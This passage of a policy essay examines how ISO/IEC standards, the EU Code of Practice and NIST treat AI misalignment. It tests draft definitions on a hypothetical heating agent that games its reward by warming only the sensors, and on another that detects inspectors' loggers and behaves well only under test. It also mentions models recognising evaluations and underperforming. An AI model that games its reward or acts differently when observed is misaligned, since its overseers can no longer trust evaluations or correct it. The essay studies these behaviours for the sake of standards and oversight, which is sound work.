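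In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report's case far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the report's public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

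A 42001 auditor could look at the same material and find nothing wrong, because the company has identified the risk, assessed it, recorded the limits of its assessment and decided what to accept. Jurkovic and colleagues asked instead whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Birch's auditor never reached that question, and it was the one on which the reviewers and Anthropic disagreed.

METR (2026) had raised a related doubt in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive the alignment assessment could be if the model recognised that it was being tested. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's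 own early-warning threshold. Such a threshold serves much the same purpose as a risk criterion under clause 6.1.1. An auditor checks that the criterion exists and that the company applied it, while METR checked whether Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly.

The comparison doesn't favour METR in every way. The October review was relatively lightweight, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the conclusions didn't change, but a certifier couldn't let a client veto its decision. For the November review, METR had much deeper access, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so.

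Under the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two. Anthropic received its certificate about nineteen months before the risk report, when the models in that report didn't exist. A three-year term makes sense for a management system, which should keep working as products change, but a finding about a particular model's goals may be out of date as soon as the developer trains the next one.

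### Should the organisation choose the risks?

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can say that this is by design. The standard is meant to apply to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and Annex D mentions health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy. No single list of risks would suit a hospital, an army and a bakery that uses AI to forecast sales. The introduction states that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes". A fixed list would also date quickly, and it might encourage people to tick off the items without thinking further.

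This defence explains why ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't *require* anyone to treat misalignment as a serious risk, which is surely right for the bakery, but not why nothing in the document even suggests doing so. The standard mentions data poisoning, although the bakery can ignore that too.

Under clause 4.1, every organisation "shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue". The bakery can quickly decide that it isn't, but it has to consider the question. A similar clause could have required organisations to consider whether a system might pursue an aim that nobody intended. Birch could still have answered "not relevant", but an auditor would then have had an answer to examine and a reason to ask how Birch knew.

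A more basic criticism, from researchers at the European Commission, is that ISO/IEC 42001 addresses risk at the level of the organisation, while regulators of AI products need to know about the risks of the product. Clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.4 partly address this criticism. Both require the organisation to consider consequences for people outside it, so the standard is not only about protecting the company.

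The criticism is sound on the main point, though. Under 42001, the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor judges the management system. A product assessor would assess the claims agent itself against criteria written by someone else, and would refuse to pass it if it didn't meet them. Birch could keep its management certificate even if its agent failed such an assessment, and the two verdicts wouldn't contradict each other.

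According to the introduction to the final draft of 42006, a 42001 certificate can feed into a certification scheme for products, processes and services under ISO/IEC 17065, so the company doesn't have to repeat the same tests. Such a scheme could examine what the claims agent does to people who are about to give up, but somebody would first have to write the criterion that the agent must meet.

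## Could misalignment be written as a standard term?

ISO and IEC could define misalignment using words already in their standards, and their drafting rules wouldn't prevent it. A definition based on behaviour is easier to check, but it can miss a system that behaves well only when tested. A definition based on the learned goal covers that system, but assessors can't yet measure a learned goal reliably. So a committee could probably use the term in requirements about what organisations do, but not yet in a pass/fail criterion for the system itself.

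### What do the drafting rules ask for?

Committees follow the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, when they write a standard. Under these rules, a definition must be able to replace its term in a sentence, and it can't contain a requirement. Requirements must be objectively verifiable, which rules out wording such as "sufficiently aligned".

ISO's *Terminology work* (2000), known as ISO 704, explains how to write definitions in any field, mostly using pencils and trees as examples. The current edition (2022) keeps the substitution rule and still lists circular, inaccurate and negative definitions as deficient. The table applies some of the rules, with examples from the 2000 edition.

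| Rule | ISO's example | Consequence for "misalignment" |
|---|---|---|
| Don't repeat the term in its definition | "Tree height" can't be the "tree height measured from the ground" | "Failure to be aligned" won't do |
| Don't let in the wrong things | A "mechanical pencil" that is just a barrel and a refill could be a ballpoint pen | "Failure to meet expectations" lets in every bug |
| Define what something is, unless an absence is essential to it | A "deciduous tree" isn't just a tree that isn't evergreen, but "nonconformity" is the non-fulfilment of a requirement | The exception probably applies, since misalignment is the lack of a match |
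| Define one concept at a time | An entry for "lead pencil" shouldn't also explain graphite | "Learned goal" needs its own entry |
| Prefer neutral terms | "Genetic engineering" replaced "genetic manipulation" | Some companies might prefer "goal difference" |

The last rule is weaker than it looks, because ISO also wants committees to respect established usage unless they have compelling reasons to change it.

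A definition should normally start with the broader category the term belongs to, then give the characteristics that set it apart. The committee would therefore have to decide whether misalignment is a behaviour, a difference between goals, a tendency or a risk. The entry might also need a subject label, because ISO/IEC 42001 already uses "alignment" for documents that match each other. ISO uses such labels for "pointer", which means one thing in programming and another on a computer screen.

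The committee doesn't have to settle whether machines have goals, which some people will dispute. The 2022 edition includes unicorns and scientific hypotheses among the objects that terminology can deal with, and calls discussions of whether an object really exists "unproductive".

### Three faults in a heating system

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to heat an office building. He wants everyone's desk to be between 20 and 22°C during office hours. Three versions of the agent go wrong:

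- The first has learned to keep the desks warm, but a mistake in the calendar code shuts the heating down at noon every Friday.
- The second earned a reward in training for every minute that the wall sensors read 21°C. It learned to run the radiators under the sensors and leave the others off, so the far desks are at 17°C.
- The third comes from retraining the second with a penalty for cold desks. Only the inspectors' temperature loggers can measure the desks, and they join the building's network on inspection days. The agent learned to heat the desks when it detects loggers and to heat just the sensors on other days.

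A good definition should exclude the calendar bug and include the other two. The original specification covers only the wall sensors, but the landlord adds the desks before retraining the agent.

A definition based on behaviour might read:

> **misalignment**: behaviour of an AI system that conforms to its specification but differs from its intended behaviour

A definition based on the learned goal needs two entries:

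> **learned goal**: goal that best explains the behaviour of an AI system across the situations it could encounter
>
> **misalignment**: difference between the learned goal of an AI system and the goal that a given stakeholder intends it to pursue

Both definitions of misalignment pass the substitution test. When either one replaces the term in "The supplier looked for misalignment", the sentence becomes wordy but keeps its meaning.

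| Case | Behaviour definition | Goal definition |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar bug | Correctly excluded, because cold sensors on Friday breach the specification | Correctly excluded, if assessors don't mistake the bug for a goal |
| Agent that games its reward | Correctly included, because the sensors read 21°C and the desks are cold | Correctly included, because it aims at warm sensors |
| Agent that behaves well only under test | Wrongly excluded | Correctly included, even on inspection days |

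### Where does the behaviour definition fail?

The phrase "conforms to its specification" excludes ordinary bugs such as the Friday shutdown, which would otherwise count as misalignment because nobody intended it. But the phrase also excludes the third agent, because it breaches the new specification on ordinary days, when its desks are cold, and behaves as intended on inspection days.

If the landlord hadn't added desks to the specification, the same agent would count as misaligned on ordinary days. By writing a better specification, he turns misalignment into nonconformity without changing the agent. Defining the term this way would give companies a reason to write more into their specifications just to avoid the label "misaligned".

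The definition also covers side effects that have little to do with goals. Suppose the pipes bang whenever a perfectly good agent opens a valve, and the specification doesn't mention noise. The agent meets its specification, but its behaviour isn't what the landlord intended, so it counts as misaligned even though a slower valve would fix the problem.

### Where does the goal definition fail?

The difficulty in applying the goal definition is deciding which goal "best explains" an agent's behaviour. Suppose the landlord has records for 40 working days, four of them inspection days. "Keep the desks warm" correctly predicts the third agent's behaviour on only four days, while "keep the desks warm when loggers are connected" predicts it on all 40, so the second explanation is clearly better. But an inspector who sees only the inspection days would find that both explanations fit equally well.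 The goal definition classifies the agent correctly, but gives her no new way to discover its goal. The same problem can arise with language models, some of which can recognise tests.

A list of what the agent did each day would also fit all 40 days, without explaining anything. The goal "keep the desks warm except on Friday afternoons" perfectly fits the behavior caused by the calendar bug. So the committee would have to say how assessors should balance fit against simplicity, or what evidence would show that a system is actually pursuing a goal.

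One possible way to tell a goal from a bug is to interfere with the system and see how it reacts. If a caretaker turns a radiator back on at one o'clock on Friday, an agent that was trying to keep afternoons cold would turn it off again, while a system with the calendar bug would leave it on. This works for heating, where the caretaker can repeat the experiment every week, but it would be risky with an agent that controls something dangerous.

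The definition is also too broad, because it counts any difference between two goals. Chin and colleagues, in their work on control, define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. That suggests a more precise test. Let *H* be the set of outcomes the landlord would accept, and *G* the set of outcomes that would satisfy the agent's learned goal. The agent is aligned with him if:

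*G* ⊆ *H*

This means he accepts every outcome that satisfies the agent's goal. An agent that aims for exactly 21°C at every desk passes, although its goal is narrower than his. The agent that heats sensors fails because its goal can be met with warm sensors and cold desks.

But almost any system would now fail the test, because no realistic goal excludes every outcome the landlord would object to. "Every desk at 21°C", for example, allows outcomes in which the gas bill triples. The committee could limit the test to "reasonably foreseeable" outcomes, a phrase from Guide 51. That would make the definition usable, but it would leave out the surprises that people worry about most.

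The words "given stakeholder" matter in a different kind of case. Volkswagen's diesel cars also performed well only under test, because the company's software reduced emissions when it detected one. Engineers had written the software to do that, so it did what its makers intended while deceiving regulators. This was fraud, but it wouldn't count as misalignment with Volkswagen under either trial definition.

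### How do other official texts word the idea?

European and American officials already write about misalignment, though none of the following texts defines it.

| Text | Wording | Kind of thing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 12 (2024) | Objectives "may be different from the intended purpose" | A difference between a system's objectives and its purpose |
| NIST's draft profile for generative AI (2024) | "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" | Part of a risk category about people and AI |
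| EU Code of Practice (2025) | "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" | Two model tendencies that can cause risk |
| NIST's request on AI agents (2026) | Models that "pursue misaligned objectives" | An example of a security risk |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, treats the subject most fully. The Code is voluntary, and according to the Commission, its safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these companies can also show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026.

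Appendix 1.3.2 of the chapter lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values as separate "propensities", meaning a model's tendencies to show certain behaviours or patterns. The distinction covers cases such as a fraudster's system for finding gullible pensioners, which is aligned with his intent but not with human values. The list has other entries for unreliable performance, bias and harmful resistance to changes in goals, so a provider would find it hard to argue that it had dealt with misalignment just because its model rarely makes mistakes.

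In the Code, misalignment is a possible source of the risk called "loss of control", in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This makes sense for the most dangerous models, but it leaves the landlord without a term for an agent that fails to keep his tenants warm, even though he can easily switch it off.

The glossary has no entry for misalignment, but it defines "deception" and gives the example of a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. The heating agent instead performs better during inspections. Its behaviour would probably still count as deception, because the definition also covers behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others".

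Even without a definition, the chapter requires providers to consider the listed propensities when they identify risks. Their evaluators should get adequate access to the model, including its internal activity and written reasoning where appropriate. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is a suitable time for most evaluations. With that access, someone evaluating the heating agent could look for an internal signal that responds to loggers.

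NIST has moved the idea of misalignment between categories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) quoted the phrase about goals from NIST's draft, which placed it under "Human-AI Configuration", a category that mostly concerns people who trust an AI system too much or too little. The final definition of that category, as quoted in *Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026), covers overreliance, automation bias and emotional entanglement, but omits the phrase about goals.

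Misalignment reappeared as a security matter in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). NIST distinguished attacks on models and deliberately planted backdoors from the risk that "uncompromised models", which no attacker has tampered with, might still threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity. Its examples are models that game their specifications "or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". This wording treats gaming a specification as one way to pursue a misaligned objective, so it groups the second and third heating agents together. But a cold desk would not normally count as a security incident. The landlord would have to argue that heating the sensors compromises the integrity of their data, which is probably not what NIST had in mind.

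### What about the European standards for the AI Act?

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have been writing standards to help companies show that high-risk AI systems comply with the AI Act. In 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data governance, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Alignment isn't among them. The first draft reached public enquiry in October 2025: prEN 18286, on quality management.

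Their drafters have to work with the Act's vocabulary, which in one respect suits misalignment better than ISO/IEC 22989 does. The Act defines an AI system as working towards "explicit or implicit objectives", with no requirement that humans define them. Recital 12 adds that these objectives can differ from the system's intended purpose, which is nearly the goal definition in ordinary words. However, the recital may refer to something harmless, such as a model that learned to predict text and now answers customers' questions. Recitals also help people interpret a law but don't create obligations.

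Alignment could still enter these standards through human oversight. Manheim and Homewood point out that neither the Act nor the Code defines meaningful human oversight, which leaves ISO, CEN and CENELEC to do so. A committee explaining what overseers should look for could reasonably mention a system pursuing the wrong goal. Manheim and Homewood also worry that rules on oversight will codify vague concepts, and a hurried definition of misalignment could do the same.

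### Do existing terms suffice?

Opponents of a new term have a good starting point in ISO 704, which requires drafters to check whether a term already exists before they create one. The landlord could call the third agent's cold desks a "nonconformity" and call the second agent unreliable because it doesn't show "consistent intended behaviour". Every case in the heating example already has a word for the fact that something went wrong.

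Companies and trade groups have taken a similar view of security frameworks. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) reviewed responses to NIST's request and found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks rather than build new ones. It lists Amazon, Microsoft and the Georgetown research centre CSET among those who hold this position. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic cybersecurity practices remain relevant but need adapting for agents.

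This supports the claim about vocabulary only indirectly, because a company can want to keep its security framework and still want to add a new word to it. The EU Code extends an old term, "insider threats", to include hostile operations by AI models as well as by disgruntled employees. The heating agent isn't hostile to anyone, so that extension wouldn't cover it.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, described a harder case to NIST, in which an agent with legitimate access could pursue a misaligned objective through steps that are each permitted. Existing terms for access, faults and breaches don't describe this agent well until its actions add up to visible damage. Even where an existing term does apply, as with the landlord's cold desks, it doesn't distinguish a bug from a wrong goal.

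### Who wants a new term?

MIRI asked NIST to make misalignment a separate category. It argued that misalignment needs different measurements, precautions and mitigations from the other problems under Human-AI Configuration, and that it can arise without any human interacting with the system. The heating agent supports the second point, since it learned about the loggers without anyone trusting it too much.

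A terminology committee would reject MIRI's proposed wording, however. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) define misalignment risks as those that arise when a system's "objectives, actions, or behaviors" don't align with human "values, intentions, or expectations". This is circular because it uses the word "align". It is also too broad for a vocabulary entry. The two lists give nine combinations, and one of them, behaviour that doesn't match expectations, would include the Friday shutdown. That breadth was acceptable for MIRI's purpose, because MIRI was only naming a category in a list of risks.

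Work on the related term "loss of control" offers a better argument for a new term. Chin and colleagues complain that people discuss loss of control at length without first establishing what control is, and may be trying to solve an undefined problem. Similarly, officials in Brussels and Washington use "misalignment" for a tendency, a cause of risk and a security example, so a company that has to satisfy both can't be sure they mean the same thing.

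### Is the measurement science too immature?

A third position is that standards bodies should wait to define misalignment. According to a summary, *NIST AI 600-1*, the final profile for generative AI, describes the science of measuring AI safety as immature and leaves out speculative future risks. This reasoning could support waiting, though NIST didn't conclude that misalignment should be left undefined. If assessors can't measure a learned goal, two competent laboratories might examine the same agent and reach opposite verdicts.

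That is a strong reason not to write "the AI system shall be free from misalignment", since nobody could verify it and the Directives would therefore exclude it. It is a much weaker reason not to define "misalignment", because the verifiability rule applies to requirements. People needed the word "infection" before they had a reliable test for one, partly to discuss how to build the test.

Defining misalignment early is still somewhat risky. ISO prefers terms based on characteristics that are unlikely to change quickly with technology, and researchers may stop finding "learned goal" a useful way to describe models that behave quite differently in different settings. A Technical Specification would be a sensible place to try the term first, because these documents are provisional.

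Meanwhile, a committee could write a requirement that doesn't depend on measuring the goal directly:

> For each AI system, the organization shall record the goal that users intend for the system, at least one other goal that would explain its test results equally well, and the result of a test in which the two goals lead to different actions.

An auditor could verify this from documents. For the second heating agent, the other goal would be "keep the sensors warm", and a thermometer on a far desk would show whether the agent was pursuing it. For the third, it would be "keep the desks warm when loggers are connected", and the landlord would need a thermometer that doesn't join the network to check. Either thermometer would cost him about £10.

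A company could cheat by choosing a silly alternative, such as "keep the lifts warm", so the committee might want someone outside the development team to make the choice. An honest team could also miss the right alternative, just as the landlord would buy the second thermometer only if he already suspected that loggers mattered.
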